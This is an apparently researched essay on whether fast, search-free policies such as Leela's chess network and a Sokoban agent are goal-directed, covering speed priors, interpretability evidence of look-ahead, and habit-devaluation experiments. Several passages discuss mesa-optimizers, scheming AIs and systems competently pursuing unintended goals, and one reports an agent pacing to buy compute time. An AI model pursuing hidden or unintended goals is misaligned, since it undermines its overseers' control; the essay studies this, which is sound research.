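A steep charge for time tends to favour the table. *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, considers whether a preference for fast programs would help in training safe systems. One objection in the post is that a strong enough preference selects a table that memorises everything. The list of a billion chess moves is such a table. If the charge favours a table for almost any behaviour, we learn little about fast policies in particular from the table's lack of a goal.

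Even a less extreme charge for time favours shortcuts. In the post's example, perfect spheres bounce around in a cube, and during training most of them collide only with near neighbours. The short program checks every pair of spheres. A fast program checks only neighbouring pairs, which works until the spheres mix. With 100 spheres, the short program checks 4,950 pairs, while the fast one checks only about 300 if each sphere has six neighbours. A description chosen largely for speed can therefore fit everything observed so far and still mispredict what happens next. This is a serious defect in a test for goals, because people attribute goals partly to predict behaviour in new situations.

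A commenter replied that a lookup table isn't always fastest. One can measure the time a circuit takes by its depth, the number of steps on the longest path from input to output. Picking one of $n$ entries takes a depth of about $\log_2 n$, because each two-way choice halves the entries left, so a table with a billion entries needs about 30 steps. Checking whether a number is odd takes only one step, because the last bit gives the answer. For a function this simple, a penalty on depth favours the rule over the table.

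The reply was that realistic tasks need more depth than a table does. That appears to be true of chess networks. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained has 16 layers and represents each part of its input with 1,024 numbers. Adding up 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 rounds, and every layer does this at least once, so the network needs at least 160 rounds of addition. A table of a billion positions would be faster, even with some extra steps to match the position on the board.

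The commenter's more realistic proposal also counts the time a signal takes to travel along the wires. The width of a three-dimensional memory grows with the cube root of the number of entries, so a billion entries make a cube 1,000 entries wide. A table with a billion times as many positions would be a million entries wide, and one that covered all of chess would be far wider. The network's 270 million weights would fit in a cube about 650 wide, and it uses the same weights for every position. Counted this way, the table competes well with the network on a fixed sample of moves but can't compete with it over the whole game.

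The lookup-table objection therefore depends on how one measures time and how much behaviour the description has to cover. It succeeds against a steep charge for time applied to a fixed list of moves, the kind of charge that makes the argument against fast policies look plausible.

### The policy's mistakes

The claim that winning explains the policy's moves is true only up to a point. Ruoss and colleagues report that a version of their network with 9 million parameters chose the move that Stockfish rated best in 63% of test positions. Counted in the same way as the corrections to the search program, the network's actual move takes an average of

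$$0.95+0.37\log_2 29\approx2.7\text{ bits},$$

where 0.95 bits record whether the two agree. Without any idea of what the network is trying to do, it would take 4.9 bits. The aim of winning, together with an excellent search for how to win, therefore accounts for about 44% of the information in the moves. The true share could be higher, since some of the other moves are equally good, or nearly so. The weights account for all of it, including the mistakes.

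Some of those mistakes look odd for a player that wants to win. Ruoss and colleagues describe a game in which the small network could force checkmate in three moves but chose a different check that forced it in five. Their training labels gave every forced mate a win percentage of 100%, so they did not favor the faster one. Since the network doesn't remember its earlier moves, it can switch from one winning plan to another and prolong the game until it makes a real mistake. It also receives too little of the game's history to detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw, so Ruoss and colleagues had to add a separate test for this outside the network.

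Someone who thinks the denial is correct can point to such cases. On this view, the network was reproducing Stockfish's grades and often won as a result, but it was never trying to win.

But the same reasoning would deny goals to human chess players. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a network without search that learned to predict the moves of people at different skill levels. It predicted 53.25% of moves correctly on average, compared with 40.43% for the best Stockfish setting and 44.00% for the strongest version of Leela. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), which introduced the original Maia networks, found a similar gap. The worst result for those networks, 46%, was as good as the best result for any Stockfish or Leela version. Engines that calculate how to win are poor models of people because people make mistakes, and a network trained on human games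 learns which mistakes they make.

In the results from Tang and colleagues, the best Stockfish setting predicted 36.86% of moves in the lowest skill group and 44.61% in the highest. The goal of winning therefore explains the stronger players' moves better, but nobody concludes that the weaker players don't want to win. Winning presumably matters to both groups, and the stronger players are better at it.

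The rule for choosing between descriptions gives strange results when applied to people, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a short search program predicted human moves as well as Stockfish does, and that the weights of the human-predicting network took 440 million bits, like AlphaZero's. Counting bits as before, the network would save about 0.6 bits per move over the search program, so it would need about 700 million moves to make up for the length of its weights. Someone who plays 100,000 games in a lifetime makes around 4 million moves. Under this rule, each individual player would therefore count as wanting to win, but the players on a large website, taken together, would not.

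A better reply to the objection from mistakes is to add the player's limits to the description. Newer models of human play suggest that this can help. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, which predicts moves in fast online games from the position and the players' ratings. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tested a model that also uses information about the players' time. Its accuracy was 1.34 percentage points higher than Maia-3's overall, and 4.92 points higher when the player was about to run out of time. The comparison favored the newer model because Maia-3's training left out positions played under time pressure. But shuffling the newer model's time information removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points, so most of that gain came from the clock.

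"She wants to win and has five seconds left" thus predicts more than "she wants to win". A similar description of a fast policy might be "it plays to win, but often misses mates longer than three moves and doesn't care how long winning takes". This is much shorter than the policy's weights and covers several known mistakes, but nobody has measured how much of a policy's behaviour such a description would capture. If it captured most of the behaviour, the mistakes would be evidence of limited skill, whereas if it captured little beyond the 44%, the case for denying the goal would be stronger.

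### Repairs and what they cost

One way to correct the bias against computing early is to set separate time penalties for training and for use, as Kosoy's measure allows. If each operation during training adds $10^{-16}$ bits, AlphaZero's whole training adds only a million bits, and the training program has a much lower total in bits than the weights. This holds for any penalty on operations during play, because both descriptions run the same network once training is over.

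However, the training program could still lose to a plain list of moves if the charge for computing during play were high enough. The network trained on random moves would also benefit just as much. And if there were no charge for training, a program could do all its planning in advance and store the results, so the charge for time would hardly penalise planning. The line between training and use also isn't always clear. When a meta-learned policy explores a new maze, the exploration counts as use, although the policy is learning where the reward is. A search program that stores earlier results for later positions raises the same difficulty, because its search during use also prepares it for those positions.

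Another repair is to describe behaviour over a family of tasks, as in Campolo's example of mazes of any size. This deals with lookup tables better than any adjustment to the charge for time, but someone has to choose the family. A policy head trained only on standard chess can't be expected to play well on a larger board, and its failure there wouldn't settle whether it was trying to win on the standard one.

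Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use a family of rewards to score a single fixed policy, with no charge for time. They compare two ways of producing a policy $\pi_0$. One picks a policy at random. The other picks a sparse reward function, which gives substantial rewards in only a few places, and then a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it. The score is

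$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid\text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi_0\mid\text{random policy})}.$$

If the two methods are equally likely beforehand and the observer is 90% confident that the policy came from a sparse reward, the score is 0.9/0.1, or 9. Policies that do well on many such rewards score higher.

To make this practical, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the probability. In 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each, the most useful clue was whether a policy chose actions that left it where it was, which policies produced by optimizing a reward did less often. This clue is sensible on average but would be misleading for a policy whose goal is to guard one place. The method can't be applied directly to language models, so there they trained a classifier to recognise whether a model's training had scored all the words in a text or only one. It also worked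 on a second dataset, but recognising a sparse training signal is not enough to recognise a goal.

The simplest repair is to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. The policy head might then be strongly goal-directed towards winning but less so than the full program. This fits the evidence well, because both the aim of winning and the policy head's limits help explain its moves. MacDermott and colleagues found that their score varies by degree in the same way. In a grid of 40 squares with a goal and a cliff, an optimal policy's score for the goal fell towards zero as they made it take random actions more often.

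But degrees need a scale, and the highest possible MEG score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options in each. In noughts and crosses, the first player has at most 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 options, so the score can't exceed $\ln 945$, or 6.9. For forty chess moves with 30 options each, the limit is $40\ln30$, or 136. A chess player that reached a twentieth of its maximum would score about as high as is possible in noughts and crosses. Dividing each score by its maximum would make the two games comparable, but the result would no longer measure how much evidence there is for a goal.

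The score is also hard to compute in large environments, and computing it requires being able to run different policies there. MacDermott and colleagues add that a low score isn't evidence that a policy has no goal, because the observer may have measured the wrong variables.

The last repair is to charge for the observer's time instead of the system's. This is close to Dennett's original idea, since the intentional stance lets a spectator predict the network's moves without doing its arithmetic by hand. An opponent who has never seen the weights couldn't do that arithmetic at all. Whether the network did its computing before or during the game makes no difference to the spectator.

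A programmer with a computer and a copy of the weights can predict the move exactly by running one pass through the network, which in the chess estimates takes about a thirtieth as many operations as a plain search. Attributing a goal to the policy therefore saves the programmer no time on a single move, though it may still help with questions about where a game is heading. So the policy has a goal for the spectator but perhaps not for the programmer.

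*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) accepts this kind of dependence for goal-directedness in general. It argues that no measure can be objective, because each one only shows how well some formal model fits a system, and it recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations. Dennett would answer that the pattern in the moves is real even for an observer who doesn't need it. Both could be right about the chess network, since anyone could find the pattern, but its usefulness depends on what else the observer can compute. An account that penalizes the observer's use of time measures that usefulness, so it can't determine whether the network has a goal without specifying the observer.

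## Whether fast policies search inside the network

Behavioural measures can't distinguish a network from a search program that plays the same moves. Some researchers think the difference still matters, because in their view having an objective depends on a particular kind of internal mechanism. Finding out whether a fast policy has that mechanism requires looking inside the network to work out how it chooses moves.

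### What counts as an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of an optimizer. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A chess engine qualifies because its code contains the rule for winning and tests moves against it. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but doesn't qualify, because it runs no search. A network that has become an optimizer through training is called a mesa-optimizer.

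The same work discusses when training is likely to produce a network that searches. As with the description measures, a preference for short programs favours search, while a penalty on running time favours stored heuristics, or rules of thumb, which take longer to describe but run faster. Varied tasks also favour search, because training can tune the network only so much for each situation. A search program outside the network makes search inside it less likely, because the network then gains less by searching.

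On this argument, a policy head trained to guide a tree search is unlikely to perform a search of its own. But a network of fixed size takes the same time to run whether its layers contain heuristics or the steps of a search, so training can't make a pass faster by favoring heuristics. The constraint is that the network has to finish whatever it computes by the last layer.

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski questions whether internal search should be the standard. A selection process can try out many candidates, evaluate each one and keep the best. A control process acts in its actual circumstances and can't go back to see what another action would have done. A chess engine selects moves on its internal board and uses them to control the game. A thermostat controls a temperature without selecting anything. Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection, but a system can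 steer events very effectively by control alone.

Matthew Barnett argued in *Malign Generalization without Internal Search* (2020) that a system can competently pursue the wrong outcome without any internal search, so a definition that requires search may miss some of the systems people worry about. In the invented balloon maze, for example, fixed rules for turning towards magenta could reliably take a system to the magenta balloon, even if its designers wanted it to go elsewhere.

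In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" from "messy" goal-directedness. A clean system has a general ability to achieve goals and a separate representation of the goal, so changing the representation would direct the same ability at a different goal. In a messy system, many overlapping heuristics produce goal-directed behaviour, and no single part contains the goal. A network could therefore fail the structural definition and still be goal-directed in the messy sense.

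In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) ask whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They measure planning by behaviour instead.

Experiments on a network's internals bear on three separate claims. The network might represent moves it will make later. It might compare alternative futures and choose between them by how good they are. It might also represent a goal, meaning something that determines which futures count as good. The definition of an optimizer depends on comparison and a goal, but representations of future moves are the easiest of the three to detect.

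### How much search fits into one pass

Millidge doubts that current networks do much internal search, because a forward pass has a fixed length. An ordinary search can continue until it finds a good enough move, and its later steps depend on what the earlier ones found. But a network has to produce its output after its last layer, however hard the position is.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer version of Leela's policy network. Information can travel between squares of the board only once per layer, or 15 times in total. The network can't copy AlphaZero's 800 simulations step by step, because each simulation uses the results of earlier ones. But each layer does many computations in parallel, so the limit doesn't rule out a shallow search that follows several lines at once.

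Space is limited too. Between layers, the network stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 27,000 possible lines for the next three half-moves (White, Black and White again), which leaves fewer than two numbers per line. This rough calculation suggests that any look-ahead in the network must ignore most possible lines.

### Future moves in a chess network

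Leela's network is a good test case for distillation because its developers trained it to imitate tree searches that used an earlier network. Jenner and colleagues ran it without a search program. It is a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and it treats each square of the board roughly as a language model treats a word. Components called attention heads move information between squares. Researchers can therefore examine what the network stores at a particular square.

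The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that the main network solved but a smaller, weaker Leela network could not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information stored at h4, even though the rook isn't there yet.

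To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching.

1. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece. They chose changes that strongly affected the main network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to explain the difference.
2. They ran the main network on the original and the changed position and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes along the way.
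3. They ran it on the original again, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. They measured how much the log odds of the right move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, fell. A large fall means that the square held information the network needed.

In layer 10, patching the square where the player's following move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the immediate move, averaged only 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%.

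One attention head in layer 12 seems to carry the information back from the future move to the present one (from h4 to g6 in the example). Setting that single connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 connections to zero together.

Jenner and colleagues also found heads that connect squares the way particular pieces move, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In each puzzle, they took the heads for the type of piece that would land on the future landing square and blocked them from carrying information away from it. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Blocking heads for other types of piece made little difference. The network therefore seems to compute what a piece could do from a square the piece hasn't reached.

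Finally, they trained a probe, a small model that reads information from another network's activations. It identified the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so most of the information must come from what Leela's network had learned rather than from the probe.

These results apply to a narrow set of positions. The researchers kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, choosing ones that probably require look-ahead. In 83% of these, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. The network clearly represents future moves in some tactical positions, but its ordinary moves may depend much more on heuristics.

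In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) looked for information about later moves in the same network. He could read some information about the seventh half-move, which is the player's own fourth move, with accuracy that was low but still better than on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 also helped with later moves when their landing squares formed the same pattern. This reuse suggests a fairly general procedure, since separate heuristics for each distance would not need to share a head.

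However, the procedure varies with the type of position. In the invented position with the queen sacrifice, all three moves land on the same square, d8, and puzzles of that type depended more on two heads in layer 11. The head in layer 12 mattered more when a line ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer mattered more when it didn't.

The opponent's replies are a notable gap in the evidence for search, since a search for a forced win would normally depend on what the opponent can do. Cruz could decode the replies with probes, but patching the squares they landed on had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the ones the player's moves landed on. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the best reply doesn't make the first move look any worse.

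Much of this evidence might also be explained by the network recognising a familiar tactical pattern as a whole, if its representation of the pattern includes the later squares. Cruz acknowledges that his results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The heads that follow piece movements are some evidence for planning, because they seem to compute consequences from the particular position.

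### Plans in Sokoban

Stronger evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. Guez and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one move to the next, to play it. The network learned from rewards alone, with no search to imitate and no explicit model of the game. Before each move, it runs three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation in sequence.

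The network solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for a large network without memory. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels, its success rate rose by about 5%. The network received no new information while standing still, so the extra computation must have helped.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside a network of this type. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Across the whole board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.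 The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait and so had longer to compute.

To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short way and a long way to the boxes. The agent normally took the short way. They added the activation pattern for "never steps here" to squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route and solved the level in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for random patterns. A similar intervention on a box's route succeeded in 80.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

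In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. They also found that the agent sometimes walks in circles before an irreversible push. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, and they concluded that training had rewarded the agent for gaining time to compute.

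This qualifies Millidge's claim. A fixed number of layers limits what a network can compute before one move, but a network with memory can spread the work over several moves if it loses little by waiting. The chess network studied by Jenner and colleagues can't do this, because it receives only the current position and keeps none of its computation from earlier moves.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the Sokoban network builds a plan. The network has sets of activations, called channels, each with one value for every square of the board. A high value in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later move right.

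1. It marks short pieces of route next to boxes and targets.
2. Learned weights extend these pieces one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Other weights allow turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights spread these values back along the route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where pieces of route conflict, the one with the higher values suppresses the other.

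Erasing what 59 of these route channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the remaining 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the route channels cut it by 41.3%. The researchers also multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network then solved a 40×40 level, despite having trained only on 10×10 levels. A store of memorised routes would not easily explain that result.

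Results from Sokoban may not apply to chess. The network's layers spread information between neighbouring squares, which suits finding routes on a grid, and Sokoban has no opponent. The network also learned to plan by being trained on rewards, so the results show that a fast policy can develop internal planning, but not that distillation from search produces it.

### Whether the network compares alternatives

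Any policy that scores moves and picks the one with the highest score compares them in a trivial sense, but so would a lookup table of scores. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition of search, in which a system generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value.

Cruz tested for something close to this on 609 chess puzzles in which Leela's network gave two good moves about equal probability. Patching the square of a later move in one line often shifted the network's choice towards the other line. The choice therefore depends on information about what would follow each move. But this doesn't show that the network compares the two lines, because two separate calculations, each adding support to its own first move, would produce the same result.

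Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found roughly this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They broke down the computation of a newer Leela network into features, such as "the opponent's rook covers this square", and listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's two preferred moves. Of all the features on either list, only 7.05% on average were on both, and the figure fell to 1.63% when the network strongly preferred one move. Removing a feature had a large effect on later features for the same move and very little on those for the other.

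The network appears to score candidate moves largely in parallel. Its design encourages this, because the output layer calculates each move's score from only the square the piece leaves and the square it reaches. Lin and colleagues measured how separate these calculations are, but didn't test for a step that compares the moves. Choosing the highest score would amount to a simple search if every score reflected the quality of a predicted outcome, but nobody has shown that the scores do.

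An example from Lin and colleagues suggests that fast policies often don't search inside the network. White can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for the opponent's rook coverage onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn, the probability of the queen move sensibly fell to 9.3%. But removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the mate, raised it to 91.7%. A search that compared outcomes would rank checkmate first with or without the g2 pawn.

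In Sokoban, the 2024 study found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or represents how good a plan is. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine. Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in their sense. Later work found that pieces of route suppress each other, so partial plans do compete. The mechanism also rejects routes that run into obstacles. It is still unclear whether a route wins because it is better or for some other reason, such as having formed first.

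The evidence that the networks compare options is therefore mixed. Both handle more than one possibility, and information about later moves affects which one they select. But neither is known to assign values to complete lines of play and pick the best.

### Solved puzzles that the network doesn't play

Internal look-ahead doesn't always determine the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same chess network as Jenner and colleagues. They found each layer's top-ranked move by switching off the later layers' contributions and passing the result to the policy head. In many puzzles, a middle layer's top-ranked move was the winning one, but the network's final output was a different move.

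Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They included only puzzles in which the network missed the first winning move but gave more than 50% probability to each of the player's later winning moves once the earlier ones had been played.

An intermediate layer might rank the right move first by luck, perhaps because it gives checks and captures high rankings in general. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated the tests for look-ahead. Future landing squares again had unusually large effects, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, and a probe could identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. They also cut the single connection in layer 12 that carries information back from the future move. Among puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead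 and the second-last layer still ranked the right move first, this cut alone removed the move from first place in 29.9%. Look-ahead seems to support many of the correct intermediate choices, but other influences also contribute.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and the network played a quiet move instead in 68.3%. Later layers gave more weight to the safety of the player's own king and to reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this caution was responsible for the quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues calculated which change in the activations would make the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then applied the opposite change near the end of the network. The network then found the winning move in 71.7% of the 8,648 puzzles.

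The experiment gives good evidence that caution suppresses winning moves. It is weaker evidence that the network had already worked out each solution, because on a general set of puzzles, the same change also let the network solve 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before. Making the network bolder helps with puzzles in general, since so many involve sacrifices. On the general set, the network solved 519 new puzzles after the change but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

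Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that would have supplied the training target for these positions, and it gave an average of 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so the fault doesn't lie in the target. Such positions probably never came up in training. A preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games seems to have carried over to these positions, where it fails.

These failures make it harder to describe a fast policy as a player that wants to win but can't calculate very far. In 45.6% of the puzzles, the winning line ends in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The network does at least some of the necessary calculation and then plays something else. A structural account of goals requires a mechanism that both looks for winning moves and controls what the system does.

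### Whether the network represents a goal

A goal is harder to find in Leela's network than a plan. The obvious candidate is the value head, which predicts the result of the game. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of the puzzles where the network chose the wrong move, the value head rated the position after the right move above the one after the chosen move. So the network has a usable estimate of who is winning. But in these puzzles the policy head picked the move without the ratings, because each one takes a separate pass through the network on a position that isn't yet on the board.

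Lin and colleagues found features in the policy network itself that respond to squares where a queen or rook could give checkmate, and Cruz's results suggest that the network handles mating lines with partly separate mechanisms. These findings show that the network represents checkmate and that the representation affects its moves. But a collection of heuristics for attacking kings, defending pieces and recognising mates could contain the same features, so the findings don't show that the network judges all its options by whether they help it win.

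The Sokoban network comes closer to having an explicit goal. Some of its channels represent the positions of the targets, and it builds plans backwards from them, so a target serves as the place where a plan has to end. The position of each target comes from the input, but the tendency to build routes to it comes from the learned weights. The 2024 study tested for an additional number that would measure a plan's value and found none, so the network may not represent how good each plan is.

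There is clear evidence that some fast policies represent future moves and use them, and partial evidence that they compare alternatives. Evidence for an explicitly represented goal is weak in chess and somewhat better in Sokoban. Neither network has been shown to fully meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, and the chess results fit Carlsmith's messy kind of goal-directedness better than the clean kind. In a clean system, an experimenter could find the part that makes checkmate count as good and reverse it, so that the network used the same look-ahead to get itself checkmated. Sandmann and colleagues' steering comes closest to this in the chess studies, but it changed how cautiously the network plays, not which outcome it plays for.

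## What happens when the goal or the situation changes

An experimenter can also change what an outcome is worth without finding a goal inside the system. Psychologists call this the devaluation test, and its logic applies to machines too. For example, once a food becomes unpleasant, a rat that has been pressing a lever because it wants the food should stop, while a rat that presses out of habit should carry on.

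### Lever presses for spoiled food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them another kind that didn't depend on pressing. The researchers then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the others an aversion to the free food. According to *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005), the reward was sucrose pellets, and the researchers paired eating them with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

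Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than rats with an aversion to a different food. Illness alone can't explain this, because later tests found the two aversions about equally strong. The rats received no pellets during the test, so they couldn't learn directly that pressing now led to something nasty. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had separately learned about the pellets.

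The test works only if the rat knows that the food has lost its value. In earlier experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, a single pairing of sucrose with illness reduced lever pressing only if the rats tasted the sucrose again before the test. Rescorla found an effect without this second tasting. To find out why, Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in a fixed order to get sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one injection to make them ill, the rats performed the second action less, but they reduced the first only if they had tasted the sucrose again. A rat that keeps working for the food may therefore not have learned that it has lost its value, and the same rat can pass the test for one action and fail it for another.

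Moderately trained rats press a lever less often once the food it delivers has been devalued, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists take this to mean that repetition has turned a goal-directed action into a habit.

### What a habit stores

*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains this change with two ways an animal can work out what an action is worth. It can search through a tree of consequences, in which pressing the lever delivers food, entering the food tray obtains it, and the food is worth 1. Or it can store only a number for each action, learned from past rewards, with no record of which food the number came from. Daw and colleagues call this second method caching. It is a form of model-free learning, which means learning the value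 of actions without learning to predict their consequences.

If illness lowers the value of the food from 1 to 0, the tree search immediately gives pressing a value of 0. The cached values of pressing and of entering the tray both stay at 1 until the animal has new experience. A standard learning rule then moves each stored value part of the way towards what follows it:

$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r+Q_{\text{next}}-Q_{\text{old}}),$$

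where $r$ is the immediate reward, $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the stored value of the next action and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1/2 and the rat now earns the worthless food. On the first trial, pressing keeps its value of 1, because entering the tray still has a stored value of 1, while entering falls to 1/2. On the second trial, pressing falls to 3/4 and entering to 1/4. The bad news moves backwards by one action per trial.

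Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on search or caching, whichever is less uncertain. Search makes better use of limited experience, but each extra step adds computational error. Caching needs more experience but very little computation. In their simulations, caching therefore took over lever pressing after long training, while search kept control of entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. Search also stayed in control in a task with two actions and two foods. Rats show a similar pattern, although the evidence on entering the tray is thin. Brain lesions also support separate systems. Damage to one area keeps heavily trained rats sensitive to devaluation, and damage to another makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to it.

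According to *Habits without Values* (Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, 2019), a habit doesn't store a value. In the paper's model, performing an action strengthens the tendency to repeat it, without encoding the outcome. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, a review of human experiments, gives a reason to prefer a model like this. It points out that model-free learning is driven entirely by rewards, which fits poorly with the idea that habits don't depend on outcomes.

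*Hierarchical Action Control* argues against the value-free account. In an experiment it describes, rats learned two sequences of actions. Devaluing an outcome didn't affect the individual responses, but the rats performed the sequence that had produced that outcome less often. A rat may therefore run through a fixed sequence without thinking about each step, and still choose the sequence for its outcome.

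Chess networks come in both varieties. AlphaZero's policy head learned how often a search chose each move, which resembles a value-free habit, although it shares parameters with a value head. The distilled network that Ruoss and colleagues trained predicts a win percentage for each legal move, which resembles a cache. If a programmer changed the distilled network's move-selection code to pick the lowest prediction, the program should play to lose against an opponent who still wants to win. Picking the prediction closest to 50% should make it play for a draw. This wouldn't work well with a policy head, which gives nearly all bad moves a probability close to zero and doesn't have to rank them by how bad they are.

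### More practice in people

Researchers have had trouble reproducing in people the finding that overtraining turns goal-directed actions into habits. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five experiments that failed to find this effect. These results weaken one reason to expect that training a policy for longer would remove whatever goal it had.

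In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal. Some practised twice with each signal and others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, which made the pedal for that wrist useless. Extra practice didn't make people more likely to keep pressing it.

In another experiment, people spent either one day or three pressing keys to earn two snacks. The one-day group averaged about 2,100 presses and the three-day group about 11,400. Everyone then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. When tested afterward, the one-day group's rate rose by 0.31 presses per second for the snack they still wanted and fell by 1.1 for the other, a difference of 1.41. The difference in the three-day group was 1.39, so more than five times as much practice had no visible effect on how well people adjusted.

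De Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into these null results. People made some responses for devalued outcomes, and the training may have been too short, since a diary study they cite found that people took 66 days on average to form a new habit. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, had more success inducing habits with a phone game in which people collected gold worth real money. After a few days of training for some people and more than a week for others, the game's warehouse filled up, which made further gold worthless for the rest of the day. According to their statistical model, people with short training then opened the game 12% as often as on the day before, compared with 23% and 28% in two groups with long training. However, an index of how far each individual adjusted showed no effect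 of training length (0.47 and 0.45).

Psychologists also use a test that reverses the connection between action and reward, so that responding prevents the reward. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) report that this test fails to detect habit induction in people too (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

In a devaluation test, a person who keeps pressing for a snack they no longer want may have a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and the test can't distinguish the two. A person who stops pressing may also have formed the habit but overridden it. This limits the comparison with fast policies, because a well-practised person can still think ahead when something changes, while a policy head playing alone lacks the search program that might have overridden it.

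### Changing the rules of a game

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah applies the same idea to his two programs for noughts and crosses, one that searches and one that reads a table. The search program uses minimax, which works from the current position and the rules and assumes that each side will choose its best move. When Shah reverses the rule so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the search program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anybody.

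Suppose the table plays crosses and starts in the top-left corner. Its opponent takes the square below, and the table takes the centre, which normally leads to a forced win. The opponent leaves the diagonal open, so the table completes it, as it would in an ordinary game, and loses on its third move.

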